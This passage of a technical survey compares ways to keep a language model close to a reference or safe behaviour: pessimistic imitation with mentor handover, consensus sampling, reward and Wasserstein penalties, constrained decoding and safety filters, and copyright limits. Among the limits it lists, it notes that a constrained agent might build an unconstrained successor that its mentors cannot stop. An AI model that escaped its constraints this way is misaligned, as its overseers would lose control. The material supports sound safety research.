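| Model 4 (dropped) | .01 | .30 | .20 | .50 | – |
| Ordinary Bayesian imitator | – | .662 | .333 | .006 | – |
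| Pessimistic imitator | – | .60 | .30 | 0 | .10 |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator gives deletion a probability of 0.6%, which reinforcement learning could amplify. The pessimistic imitator rules deletion out because two plausible models of the person give it a probability of zero.

As long as the true model of the person is among the models kept, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. Dividing by a smaller number gives a larger ratio, so KL(new‖pessimistic imitator) is at least as large as KL(new‖person). Limiting the first therefore limits the second, and an action the person would never take stays impossible. The true model is never dropped with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight. Setting α to a hundredth of w makes this probability at least 99%.

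The drawback is that the agent must sometimes stop and ask, or refuse to act if nobody is available. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite expected sum, so requests become rarer, though they may never end. If the probability at step t were 1/√t, for example, the cubes would have a finite sum but the expected number of requests would grow without limit.

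In a toy simulation, an imitator chose restaurants for a travel agency's clients, who would leave if the recommendations stopped matching their tastes. It considered about half a million possible models of the travel agent. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client left. The general guarantee is much weaker. If w is one in a million and α is a hundredth of that, the limit on the sum of cubes exceeds 10³¹.

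The method also requires one of the models to describe the person exactly, which is unrealistic, and developers to guess w well enough to choose α. Nobody knew how to build a practical version when Cohen and colleagues proposed it. They consider a group of separately trained models a possible step toward one, but hesitate to endorse it where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the group covers every important possibility.

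Another LessWrong reader objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what they could not do themselves. A person may know that curing malaria deserves a high reward without recognising the steps that lead to a cure. Cohen and colleagues accept much of this. They expect that an AI that stays close to human behaviour could perform somewhat above human level, but they offer no way to reach the best possible performance.

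### Later ways to hold back in unfamiliar situations

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) offers a similar method that runs on existing models. It draws an answer from one of several models at random and is more likely to accept it if the other models also assign it high probability. After R failed attempts, it declines to answer. If at least s of the models are safe, the risk of a harmful answer is at most R times the average risk of those s models, even if nobody knows which ones they are.

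The method answers often only if the safe models overlap. For two models, the overlap is 1 minus their total variation distance, and it can be tiny for long texts. In a small test with 30 image prompts, one of three sources hid a credit card number in its pictures. The method never returned such a picture. It declined 37% of the time with one attempt and 0% with four.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) drops the distance. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also considers it possible that rewards could fall to −L, a very large loss. Once it has learned to expect good rewards in familiar circumstances, trying anything new seems to risk a large loss for little gain. When its predicted value falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor takes over.

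Simple new events, which the reward maximiser could exploit under a KL budget, now trigger the handover. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is large enough, the agent's own optimisation never causes a given simple event before a mentor has caused it. Each extra bit in the event's description doubles the L required. The agent also learns to do at least about as well as its best mentor at almost every step, and it consults mentors less and less often.

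Like the pessimistic imitator, this agent is not computable. It avoids harmless novelty as well as dangerous novelty, including achievements beyond its mentors' abilities. It might also build a successor without the same constraints, and a mentor who takes over later may be unable to stop that successor.

Mentors can be expensive. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Plaut (2025) studies an agent that has no mentor and instead declines to act when an input is too far from familiar ones. This requires a distance between the inputs themselves.

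## Pricing changes by meaning

Deciding whether an input is unfamiliar requires a distance between inputs. Developers need a similar distance between outputs if they want a harmless rewording to count as a smaller change than a new claim. The ground cost of a Wasserstein distance, which sets how much each movement of probability counts, can supply one. *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na and colleagues, 2026) replaces the KL penalty in RLHF with a Wasserstein distance.

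The paper's opening example is a question about a picture of a small cat. The reference model says "cat", one new model says "kitten" and another says "table". If each model always gives its one word, both new models have infinite KL divergence from the reference model and the same Jensen–Shannon divergence from it.

The same thing happens with less extreme probabilities. Suppose the reference model gives "cat", "kitten" and "table" probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. Each new model moves 0.40 of probability from "cat" to one of the other words. Probability moved between "cat" and "kitten" is weighted by 0.2, and probability moved between "table" and either animal is weighted by 1.

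| Distance from the reference model | More "kitten" | More "table" |
|---|---|---|
| TV | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Reverse KL | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Wasserstein | 0.08 | 0.40 |

### From prices to a penalty on each token

A language model represents each token in its vocabulary by an embedding, a list of numbers learned during training. Na and colleagues freeze the reference model's embeddings and use the straight-line distance between two embeddings as the ground cost. They then compare the two models' next-token distributions at each position in an answer.

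Finding the exact Wasserstein distance over a large vocabulary at every position would take too long, so they add an entropy term that favours spreading probability over many moves:

minimise Σ pair(x, y) · c(x, y) − (1/λ) · entropy(pair)

Here x is the reference model's token, y is the new model's token, and a larger λ brings the result closer to the true Wasserstein distance. The solution always has the form

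pair(x, y) = a(x) · exp(−λ · c(x, y)) · b(y)

so only the scaling factors a and b remain to be found. The Sinkhorn algorithm sets a so that the totals for x match the reference model, then sets b so that the totals for y match the new model. Each step slightly upsets the other, and the algorithm alternates until the numbers settle.

The penalty for writing token y is then log b(y)/λ, which is the dual variable for that token. Up to a constant shared by all tokens, it measures how much the distance would grow if the new model gave y slightly more probability. (Na and colleagues print this formula with a minus sign, but their derivation gives a plus.) Ordinary reinforcement learning can subtract this penalty from the reward, as it does with the KL penalty.

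In the example, with their setting of λ = 100, the penalty for "kitten" in the first new model is 0.198 higher than the penalty for "cat", and the penalty for "table" in the second is 0.998 higher. Under reverse KL, the difference is 2.79 in both cases.

Two shortcuts reduce the computation. For each token, Na and colleagues store distances only to its 512 nearest neighbours and treat all other tokens as infinitely far away. At each position, they keep the 128 most likely tokens from each model and the token actually written, and pool the rest. Training then takes 4.59 hours per 1,000 steps instead of 4.48, an increase of 2.5%. Peak memory use rises more, from 64 to 79 gigabytes.

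### The comparison with other penalties

Na and colleagues trained Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, to summarise Reddit posts and hold conversations. For each penalty, they tried eight values of β and reported the best model. They had GPT-4 compare the models' answers to 50 randomly drawn prompts, and repeated this five times. The table shows how often each model beat the supervised model, which had no reinforcement learning, and how often it beat the model trained with reverse KL.

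| Penalty | Summaries: against supervised | Summaries: against reverse KL | Dialogue: against supervised | Dialogue: against reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein | .924 | .608 | .852 | .616 |
| Chi-squared | .904 | .540 | .796 | .344 |
| Reverse KL | .848 | – | .828 | – |
| Jensen–Shannon | .540 | .204 | .744 | .424 |
| TV | .364 | .052 | .748 | .376 |
| Forward KL | .316 | .040 | .808 | .564 |

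Each score is based on about 250 judgments, so the difference between .924 and .904 could easily be chance. The head-to-head wins over reverse KL are stronger evidence, but the win rates fell on other models, to .532 for summaries on the larger Gemma-7B and .560 for dialogue on Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat. The five repeats drew new prompts without training new models, so they do not show how much the results vary between training runs.

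### Why some penalties did so badly

Reinforcement learning with a forward KL or TV penalty produced worse summaries than no reinforcement learning. Na and colleagues attribute this to unstable training, because f-divergences depend on probability ratios that can become very large. Their formula for the penalty suggests a more specific cause.

Write t for new/ref. As in the method of Go and colleagues, the right penalty on each sample for reducing an f-divergence is the slope f′(t). Na and colleagues use f(t)/t. The average of f(t)/t is the divergence, but reinforcement learning treats each penalty as a fixed number and so pushes the model in the wrong direction. For reverse KL the two formulas differ only by a constant, which has no effect. For the other f-divergences they differ greatly, as this table of penalties relative to an unchanged token shows:

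| Penalty | Token 10 times rarer: f′(t) | Token 10 times rarer: f(t)/t | Token twice as likely: f′(t) | Token twice as likely: f(t)/t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | −2.3 | −2.3 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Forward KL | −9 | 23 | 0.5 | −0.35 |
| TV | −0.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Jensen–Shannon | −1.7 | 4.3 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| Chi-squared | −1.8 | 8.1 | 2 | 0.5 |

A negative penalty is a bonus, which helps a token that has become rare to recover. Under f(t)/t, that token gets a large penalty and becomes even rarer. With forward KL, the same formula also gives a bonus to a token that has become more likely, so the penalty drives the model away from the reference in both directions. The correct TV penalty is never larger than ½, so any exploding values under TV come from f(t)/t and not from the distance.

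This error should do more damage when β is larger, and the results roughly fit that. For summaries, β was 0.05 for forward KL and Jensen–Shannon but only 0.001 for chi-squared, which did well despite the same flaw. For dialogue, forward KL scored .808 with a β of just 0.0001.

The explanation assumes that the code adds these penalties to the reward in the usual way. The instructions for Na and colleagues' published code cover only the KL and Wasserstein penalties, so they don't show whether it does.

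Such an error can ruin training. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics. Training was stable when they put the plain log ratio, which gives the right slope, in the reward. It collapsed when they used the never-negative estimate of reverse KL, which is right on average but has the wrong slope. However, Sun and colleagues used that estimate in a smaller experiment without trouble.

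The low scores of forward KL, TV and Jensen–Shannon are therefore weak evidence about those distances. Reverse KL is the fairest comparison for Wasserstein because the penalty has the correct slope for both.

### A more lenient penalty

The Wasserstein and KL penalties had a correlation of 0.917 during training on summaries. After Na and colleagues multiplied each penalty by its β and put both on the same scale, the Wasserstein penalty rose by 0.579 for each unit of KL penalty, and they describe it as more lenient.

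Part of its advantage could come from this leniency rather than from weighting changes by meaning. The best β for reverse KL was 0.005, so a KL penalty with a β of about 0.003 would be similarly lenient on average. They tested 0.005 and 0.001 but nothing in between.

Computing the distance more accurately did not help either. Raising the number of Sinkhorn steps from 10 to 30 lowered the win rate against reverse KL from .608 to .536, and keeping 256 tokens per model instead of 128 lowered it to .584. If the gain came from measuring the distance accurately, these changes should not have lowered the win rate.

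Na and colleagues also tested whether the penalty tracks meaning, using BERTScore, which rates the similarity of two texts by comparing embeddings of their words. Answers with a lower Wasserstein penalty had somewhat higher BERTScores, with correlations of 0.22 for summaries and 0.17 for dialogue, compared with 0.17 and 0.02 for the KL penalty. These correlations are weak, and BERTScore is a poor measure of the changes that matter most for safety. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) reviews studies in which BERTScore stayed high when one of the two sentences was negated.

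### What a safety developer needs from the prices

None of these results measures harm. Na and colleagues asked GPT-4 only which answer was more helpful, although the dialogue data came from people who rated answers for both helpfulness and harmlessness. A model could therefore have won the comparison by giving clearer instructions for something dangerous.

A Wasserstein budget does limit harm if the prices meet one condition. Suppose the harm of any two answers differs by at most L times the price of moving between them. Then

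rise in mean harm = Σ pair(x, y) · (harm(y) − harm(x)) ≤ L · Wasserstein

so a small distance guarantees a small rise in harm. The guarantee is only as good as the worst price. If a harmless answer and one with a harm of 1 are just 0.02 apart, L is at least 50, and a budget of 0.01 allows half of all answers to switch from the first to the second. A single price was also enough to reverse the outcome in the household-chemicals example.

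The distance also stays finite when the new model writes something that the reference model never would. Na and colleagues count this as a strength, and it does make training easier, but it is also a weakness because the distance doesn't absolutely rule out such outputs, as reverse KL does.

### Opposites and negations

The condition fails if embeddings put "can" close to "cannot". They probably do, because embeddings reflect the contexts in which words appear, and opposites appear in similar contexts. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gives the example of "the water is hot" and "the water is cold", and attributes the observation to 2013 work by Mohammad and colleagues.

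The most relevant measurements come from *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry* (Korun, 2026), which covers the token embeddings of 11 older models, including BERT and GPT-2. Korun sorted each vocabulary into 40 clusters and examined 231 pairs of opposites. Pairs within the same cluster had a cosine similarity of 0.65 to 0.75 (1 means two embeddings point in the same direction), while pairs in different clusters had a similarity of 0.40 to 0.50. The average similarity between any two tokens in BERT was 0.415.

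For embeddings of equal length, a cosine of 0.70 instead of 0.415 shortens the distance by about 28%. A move between such opposites therefore counts as a smaller change than a move between random words, but still a substantial one. Korun writes that opposites in a cluster are not similar to each other, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers. The 512-neighbour limit could make the difference much larger, though. If a word's opposite is among its neighbours, the distance to it is the ordinary one, while the distance to most other words is infinite. None of these studies measured opposites in Gemma.

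Closeness also reflects spelling. *Representational Capacity* (2026) found that the nearest neighbours of many tokens are variants of the same word, such as different capitalisations. This is useful for ignoring trivial edits, but similar spelling has little to do with whether an edit is dangerous. Some tokens have no clear meaning until combined with others. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025) gives the example of "aunder", which becomes "launder" after an "l".

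### Tokens and whole answers

Even perfect penalties for changing tokens would not give the right penalties for changing answers. Suppose the reference model continues "You can" with "mix", and the new model continues it with "not mix". The method compares "mix" with "not", and the distance between those two words doesn't reflect the reversal of the advice. Both models then continue from the same words, so the rest of the answer may add no penalty. Similarly, the penalty for changing "Sorry" to "Sure" at the start of an answer doesn't account for the harmful instructions that follow.

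A ground cost on whole answers avoids this problem. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) adds a Wasserstein penalty to best-of-n sampling, based on the cosine distance between embeddings of complete outputs. For a single chosen answer, the penalty depends on its average cosine distance from the reference model's samples, so the method favours answers that resemble what the reference model usually writes. *OTROPE* (2026) uses a similar ground cost between whole prompt-and-answer pairs, but to evaluate models rather than train them. *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* (2026) penalises differences during training between the trained and reference models' internal representations of an entire answer.

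However, embeddings of whole sentences are also poor at negation. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its negation. All nine embedding models rated the negation at least as similar to the original as the paraphrase was. This example is worse than most, as the models rated the paraphrase closer than the negation 77% of the time across a larger set of near-paraphrases. But they rated the negation closer than a sentence on an unrelated topic in more than 99% of cases. If distance were measured with these embeddings, reversing a piece of safety advice would be a smaller change than replacing it with a harmless remark about something else.

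Longer texts may make this worse, since one "not" is a smaller part of the whole. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long, nearly identical sentences about research grants. Their similarity was 0.96, and it rose to 0.98 when one was negated.

### Who would set the prices

In Na and colleagues' method, the distances between words are a by-product of training a model to predict text. Nobody chooses them, but people can correct them. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (2016) uses word lists to move synonyms closer together and opposites further apart, which takes less than two minutes on a laptop. Cao gives more weight to the parts of an embedding that respond to negation, but only for tasks where negation matters, because other tasks depend more on topic.

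Neither correction accounts for how dangerous a change is. "Bleach" and "water" are not opposites, but swapping them in a recipe could kill someone, while swapping "hot" and "cold" in a weather report would usually do little harm. Distances between embeddings are also symmetric, so changing a harmful answer into a refusal counts as much as changing a refusal into a harmful answer, although a safety developer wants to make the first change and prevent the second. A ground cost can assign different values to the two directions, but someone has to choose those values.

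Fairness research has faced a similar question. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) relies on a measure of how similar two people are for a given purpose, such as a loan. It proposes making this measure public and open to revision, and says a regulator would probably impose it or a civil rights organisation would propose it.

A regulator could not review a price for every pair of tokens, let alone every pair of answers, but it could set prices for moving probability between a few broad kinds of answer. The four kinds in the household-chemicals example need six prices, one for each pair, or twelve if direction matters. A classifier would have to sort the model's answers into these kinds. If it mistook a harmful answer for a direct one, the price of moving probability between that answer and the direct ones would be zero.

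## Banning outputs while the model writes

A classifier that can recognise harmful answers can also enforce a ban on them. A ban needs no reward and no penalty coefficient, but the developer has to decide where the banned answers' probability goes. In the household-chemicals example, banning the harmful answer leaves a probability of 0.05 to reassign among the direct answer (0.50), the cautious answer (0.30) and the refusal (0.15).

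### Where the banned probability goes

The usual choice is to rescale the permitted answers' probabilities by dividing each by their total, 0.95, which gives 0.526, 0.316 and 0.158. Statisticians call this conditioning, because it gives the distribution of the reference model's answers on condition that the answer is permitted. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) treats the result as a Bayesian posterior with the language model as the prior, much as Korbak and colleagues did for the KL penalty.

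Conditioning minimises every f-divergence that stays finite under a ban. Let Z be the permitted total. Any model that obeys the ban has new/ref = 0 on the banned answers, so they always contribute (1 − Z) · f(0). For the permitted answers, Jensen's inequality (the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average) gives

Σ ref(y) · f(new(y)/ref(y)) ≥ Z · f(1/Z)

Here the weights ref(y)/Z add up to 1, and the weighted average of new/ref is 1/Z however the developer reassigns the probability. The two sides are equal when every ratio is 1/Z, as it is under rescaling. If f is strictly convex (has no straight stretches), only rescaling reaches the minimum. The minimum is log(1/Z) for reverse KL, (1 − Z)/Z for chi-squared and 1 − Z for TV. Rescaling also makes the largest ratio as small as possible, because a maximum cannot be lower than the average.

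TV is not strictly convex, so every way of reassigning the harmful answer's probability without lowering the probability of any permitted answer ties for the minimum distance, 0.05. Forward KL is infinite for any complete ban. Cutting the harmful answer's probability to one in a million gives a forward KL of 0.49, and each further tenfold cut adds about 0.115.

The table compares five reassignments. The Wasserstein column uses the earlier ground costs, with the price between harmful and direct answers set to 0.3.

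| Where the 5% goes | TV | Reverse KL | Chi-squared | Largest ratio | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaling | .05 | .0513 | .0526 | 1.05 | .024 |
| Equal split | .05 | .0516 | .0533 | 1.11 | .030 |
| All to direct | .05 | .0524 | .0550 | 1.10 | .015 |
| All to cautious | .05 | .0540 | .0583 | 1.17 | .025 |
| All to refusals | .05 | .0575 | .0667 | 1.33 | .050 |

The equal split is the least-squares choice, which minimises the sum of squared changes in probability. The last row describes a blocking filter that reads each finished answer and replaces harmful ones with a refusal. Under Wasserstein distance, the smallest change moves the banned answer's probability to the nearest permitted answer, here the direct one. If the distances between answers reflect wording, the nearest permitted answer could be the harmful one with a single step missing.

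Rescaling beats the other choices by little under reverse KL because the ban removes so little. For any new model that obeys the ban,

KL(new‖ref) = KL(new‖conditioned) + log(1/Z)

as Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, show for a single token. The gap can be much larger for a dangerous request. Suppose the reference model gives harmful answers 95% of the time, refusals 1% and other harmless answers 4%. Conditioning then has a reverse KL of 3.0 and produces 20% refusals, while a blocking filter has a reverse KL of 4.4 and produces 96% refusals.

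A safety developer may still prefer the blocking filter, because classifiers miss some harmful answers. If the classifier catches only 90% of the harmful answers in this case, the ones it misses make up 9.5% of the original output. The blocking filter leaves that share at 9.5%. Conditioning changes the model less, but it scales up the probability of everything that passes, including the missed answers, so 66% of its output is harmful.

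### Masking tokens one at a time

A developer can sample exactly from the conditioned distribution by drawing complete answers and discarding the banned ones. This takes 1/Z draws on average, where Z is the probability that the model's answer is allowed, so it takes few draws when banned answers are rare and very many when the required format is strict. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) reports that when an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was asked for database test files that followed a fixed grammar, only 2 of 500 were valid.

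Most software for structured output therefore masks tokens instead. At each step it sets a token's probability to zero if no permitted answer could follow, and rescales the remaining probabilities. This conditions each next token on a permitted answer still being possible, but the resulting distribution over whole answers is not the model's original distribution conditioned on the answer being permitted.

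Suppose an answer starts with token A or token B, each with probability 0.5, and the ban covers 99% of A's continuations by probability and none of B's. Masking leaves A at 50% because some of its continuations are permitted, then restricts the model to the permitted 1%. Conditioning lowers A to about 1%, because permitted answers that start with A have a total probability of 0.005, compared with 0.5 for those that start with B.

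| | Answers starting with A | TV | Reverse KL | Chi-squared | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 50% | .495 | 2.30 | 49.5 | 100 |
| Conditioning | 1% | .495 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 1.98 |

TV is the same for both methods, because both move the same banned probability onto permitted answers. Reverse KL is much larger for masking, even though masking makes the smallest possible change at each token. Adding up the KL token by token shows why. Masking leaves the first token unchanged, so half of its answers start with A, where the ban then forces a KL of log 100, or 4.6. Conditioning shifts probability away from A, which adds a KL of 0.64 at the first token but means that few of its answers incur the 4.6 later.

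To condition whole answers one token at a time, the software would need to sample from

new(token) ∝ ref(token) · P(the finished answer is permitted)

where the last factor is the chance that the reference model, continuing freely after that token, ends with a permitted answer. Masking replaces this chance with 1 whenever it is above zero. Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, prove that masking is exact at a given step only if the chance is the same for every allowed token.

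They also measured the TV between masking and conditioning for Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. It ranged from 0.17 to 0.68 for sets of 3 to 24 valid strings in JSON, a common data format, and reached 0.996 for strings of balanced brackets. The bracket task is an extreme case, since without the mask the model would write a valid string only about once in ten million attempts.

### Grammar-aligned decoding

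Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, named the problem of following a grammar without distorting the model's preferences among valid outputs. They asked Mixtral for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, which it produces about 90% of the time without a grammar. Their grammar allowed 00000 and every five-digit string starting with 1. Under masking, only 30% of the outputs ended in 1, because the model often generated 0 as the first digit, after which the grammar allowed only 00000.

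Their algorithm, ASAp, learns from such dead ends. It starts as ordinary masking and records how much probability the mask removed at each point in the text. The next time it reaches the same opening, it uses these records to lower its estimate of the chance of a valid ending. After drawing 00000 once, for example, it estimates that a string starting with 0 has almost no chance of a valid ending. The estimates start too high and fall towards the true values, so the samples approach the conditioned distribution.

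ASAp can converge slowly. Park and colleagues drew 2,000 samples for each of 36 problems, using the open model Mistral-7B, and on some problems the KL hardly improved. Compared with masking, ASAp cut the squared error in the outputs' expected probabilities from 1.85 to 0.80 on one set of programming problems and from 2.26 to 1.24 on another. It also found correct programs 38% more often than masking on the first set but 73% less often on the second, so being closer to the reference model's preferences did not reliably improve the programs.

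Several later methods get closer to conditioning or reach it faster:

- **Revising a draft.** Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues start from a masked sample, rewrite part or all of it under the mask, and accept or reject the new version according to how probable the reference model finds both. Ten such steps cut the KL by a factor of 2.1 to 5.1 relative to masking, depending on how much they rewrote.
- **Remembering what failed.** Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*, draw whole answers and discard invalid ones, but record every invalid continuation along the way and never sample it again. The accepted answers follow the conditioned distribution exactly from the start. In a software-testing task, the method still rejected 70% to 95% of its draws after 100 samples.
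- **Predicting validity.** Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, train a small model on 1,000 unmasked outputs to predict whether the finished text will be valid. Averaged over 14 grammars, the correction left a KL four to five times lower than masking, and generation took at most 1.25 times as long.
- **Training under the mask.** *GrammarRL* (2026) keeps the mask and trains the model on rewards for whole outputs, with a KL penalty that ties it to the original.

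*Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out that masking, ASAp and its own method differ only in how far they back up after an error. Masking goes back one token and ASAp goes back to the beginning. The new method goes back a random distance, most often to a recent token the model was uncertain about.

No known method is both exact and fast for every grammar. Nie and colleagues prove that computing the chance of a valid ending is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a difficult search problem. They also show that if the estimated chances are off by at most δ and average v over the tokens that masking would choose, the error in the next-token distribution is at most δ/(v − δ) in TV. When δ is 0.05, this limit is about 0.06 if v is 0.9, but it is 1 if v is 0.1, which guarantees nothing because TV can't exceed 1.

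### Filtering by expected safety

A parser can detect exactly when a piece of text can no longer become a valid program, but no such parser exists for harm. Almost any opening could still lead to a harmless answer, so a mask that removes only tokens that rule out a harmless answer would do nothing until the model was about to write the dangerous detail.

Einbinder and colleagues intervene earlier, while the model is still writing. They define the value of a partial answer as the chance that the reference model, continuing from there, finishes with a safe answer. Their method, value-filtered decoding, bans every next token that would leave the partial answer with a value below a threshold c, then rescales the probabilities of the remaining tokens. This is the smallest change, measured by reverse KL, that satisfies the ban at that token.

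In the A and B example, A has a value of 0.01 and B has a value of 1. Any threshold between these values removes A and gives a reverse KL of log 2 (0.69), barely above the 0.68 from conditioning. A threshold below 0.01 keeps A, so the filter behaves like an ordinary mask and gives a reverse KL of 2.30.

If the values were exact, the filter would not let an unsafe answer finish, since a finished answer has a value of either 0 or 1. In practice, a small network estimates the value from the model's activations. Einbinder and colleagues trained this network on 5,000 prompts with 16 to 24 answers each, which a Llama model labelled safe or unsafe. To generate each token, they draw one candidate and keep it if its estimated value is high enough. Otherwise, they draw 39 more and take the first that passes, or the one with the highest estimated value if none does.

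### A bound on unnecessary interventions

An intervention is unnecessary if the reference model's answer would have been safe anyway. Let p be the chance that the reference model answers a given prompt safely. With exact values, the share of its safe answers that the filter disturbs is at most

(c/(1 − c)) · ((1 − p)/p)

averaged over prompts. The proof follows a ratio as the answer grows, namely how probable the text so far is among unsafe answers divided by how probable it is among safe ones. The ratio starts at 1, and among safe answers its expected value stays at 1 whatever the length. A non-negative quantity of this kind has at most a 1/k chance of ever reaching k (Ville's inequality). The value falls below c only when the ratio exceeds ((1 − c)/c) · (p/(1 − p)), which gives the bound.

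For a prompt with p = 0.95, a threshold of 0.2 disturbs at most 1.3% of safe answers and a threshold of 0.5 at most 5.3%. For a prompt with p = 0.5, the limits are 25% and 100%, so the bound is weak on the prompts where the filter is needed most.

The proof may not hold when the values are estimated, so Einbinder and colleagues set the threshold from data. They run the reference model on 1,000 held-out prompts, keep the safe answers and record the lowest estimated value along each one. They then choose the highest threshold that would disturb no more than a chosen share α of safe answers, with a small correction for the sample size. This limit holds however poor the estimates are, provided that future prompts resemble the held-out ones, which an attacker's prompts probably would not. Poor estimates force a lower threshold, which lets more harmful answers through.

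### What the filter did in tests

The table shows results on two public sets of prompts, many of which ask for something harmful. Before filtering, 84% of answers to the HH-RLHF prompts and 86% of answers to the BeaverTails prompts were harmless. "Unchanged" is the share of all answers identical to the reference model's.

| α | HH-RLHF: harmless | Helpful | Unchanged | BeaverTails: harmless | Helpful | Unchanged |
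|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83.0% | 50.0% | 83.2% | 86.5% | 57.0% | 85.2% |
| 25% | 89.5% | 47.5% | 63.6% | 85.5% | 55.5% | 69.2% |
| 45% | 93.5% | 45.0% | 44.2% | 90.0% | 56.0% | 48.2% |
| 65% | 96.0% | 43.0% | 31.4% | 92.5% | 51.0% | 31.0% |
| 85% | 96.0% | 42.0% | 12.8% | 95.0% | 47.0% | 15.0% |

The guarantee held, and the measured rate of unnecessary interventions stayed close to α. But at α = 5%, the filter made no measurable difference to safety. At α = 45% on HH-RLHF, it reduced harmful answers from 16% to 6.5% but changed 56% of all answers, whereas a perfect filter would have changed only 16%.

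The fall in helpfulness is partly intended, because Einbinder and colleagues instructed the judge, another instance of the same Llama model, to count an answer as helpful if it complied with an unethical request. The judge also supplied the safety labels for both training and testing, so some of the improvement may come from learning quirks in its labeling. Its judgments matched the researchers' on 256 of 280 answers.

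Einbinder and colleagues compared the filter with controlled decoding, which multiplies each token's probability by exp(λ · value), a token-level version of the exponential reweighting behind RLHF. The filter was safer in 14 of 15 comparisons, some with random noise added to the estimated values and some without. This may be partly because a hard threshold ignores errors that do not push a token across it. However, controlled decoding ran at λ = 0.2, the weakest of its five settings, where the largest possible difference in value changes the odds between two tokens by a factor of only 1.22. They chose this setting to match the filter's estimated threshold, but it left controlled decoding little power to improve safety.

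The filter sometimes made a safe answer unsafe. When a user asked about Molotov cocktails, the unfiltered model declined and suggested a harmless topic. The filter rejected a token in that safe answer, and after the token was replaced, the model began describing a Molotov cocktail.

### Counting interventions and measuring KL

The share of unchanged answers depends on how the software draws its samples, although it looks like a simpler measure of change than KL. Einbinder and colleagues report a share of zero for the rival methods, but two separate runs of the same unmodified model would rarely produce identical long answers either. By the coupling interpretation of TV distance, the share of changed answers can never be lower than the TV distance, but it can be much higher.

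For a filter that redraws only rejected tokens, the count also gives a minimum for the KL. The new model can produce only answers that pass at every token, and the reference model produces such answers with probability U, the unchanged share. By the conditioning result, the reverse KL is therefore at least log(1/U). If we ignore the occasional token for which no candidate passed, the HH-RLHF figures imply an average KL of at least 0.18 at α = 5% and 0.82 at α = 45%.

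Counting the changed answers doesn't put an upper limit on the KL, because the count ignores what replaces them. In the example with A and B, masking and conditioning both leave 50.5% of answers unchanged, but their KLs are 2.30 and 0.68. A filter could change few answers and still replace every rejected one with something the reference model almost never wrote.

KL has a different limitation, as it doesn't reflect whether the banned answers were harmful. In the household-chemicals example, banning the harmful 5% gives a reverse KL of 0.0513, and so does banning a third of the refusals by mistake. The count of unnecessary interventions is zero in the first case and 5.3% of safe answers in the second, but it requires answers already labelled safe or unsafe. Every disturbed answer also counts equally, whether the filter swapped one word or ruined the whole text.

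A distance can also determine when to intervene. In *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron*, Shen, Lv and colleagues (2026) run a small safety-trained model beside the main one and compute the TV between their next-token distributions. They keep a running total of these TVs, in which older values gradually count for less. When the total crosses a threshold, the method shifts the next token's probabilities towards the safety model's, by 90% if the main model rated the prompt as risky and by 10% otherwise, and resets the total. Ordinary text on which the models disagree little is unchanged. But TV registers any disagreement, and a small model may disagree with a large one because it is worse at mathematics, so this method has no counterpart to the bound on unnecessary interventions.

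## Limiting what a model can copy

A hard ban on copying needs a list of the protected texts, and a filter that looks for exact matches can miss a passage with a few words changed. A developer can replace the list with a second model. Suppose the developer has a capable model that may have memorised protected novels and a safe model trained without them. The developer wants to stay close to both, since distance from the capable model measures lost ability and staying near the safe model limits copying.

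### Near access-freeness

In US law, a copyright holder has to show that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are substantially similar. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, therefore compare a model with one that had no access. For each protected work, they take a safe model trained without it. The new model is k-near access-free if, for every prompt and every protected work,

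D(new, safe) ≤ k

The definition does not specify D. The paper's two main choices are the logarithm of the largest probability ratio and the reverse KL, both measured from the safe model. The paper also suggests Wasserstein distances based on edits or similarity of meaning.

Suppose the safe model produces a certain passage with probability one in a billion. The table shows the highest probability the new model can assign to that passage under each budget.

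| Budget in nats | On the largest ratio | On reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000000003 | 6% |
| 10 | 0.00002 | 52% |
| 20 | 49% | 97% |

In the second row, a budget on the largest ratio lets the new model copy the passage with a probability up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times the safe model's. Under a KL budget, the highest probability allowed is roughly the budget divided by the KL divergence of copying every time. For this passage, that divergence is 20.7 nats, so a budget of 10 nats allows copying about half the time. A KL budget gives longer passages little extra protection. If the safe model's probability were 10⁻⁹⁰, 10 nats would still allow the new model to copy the passage 5% of the time.

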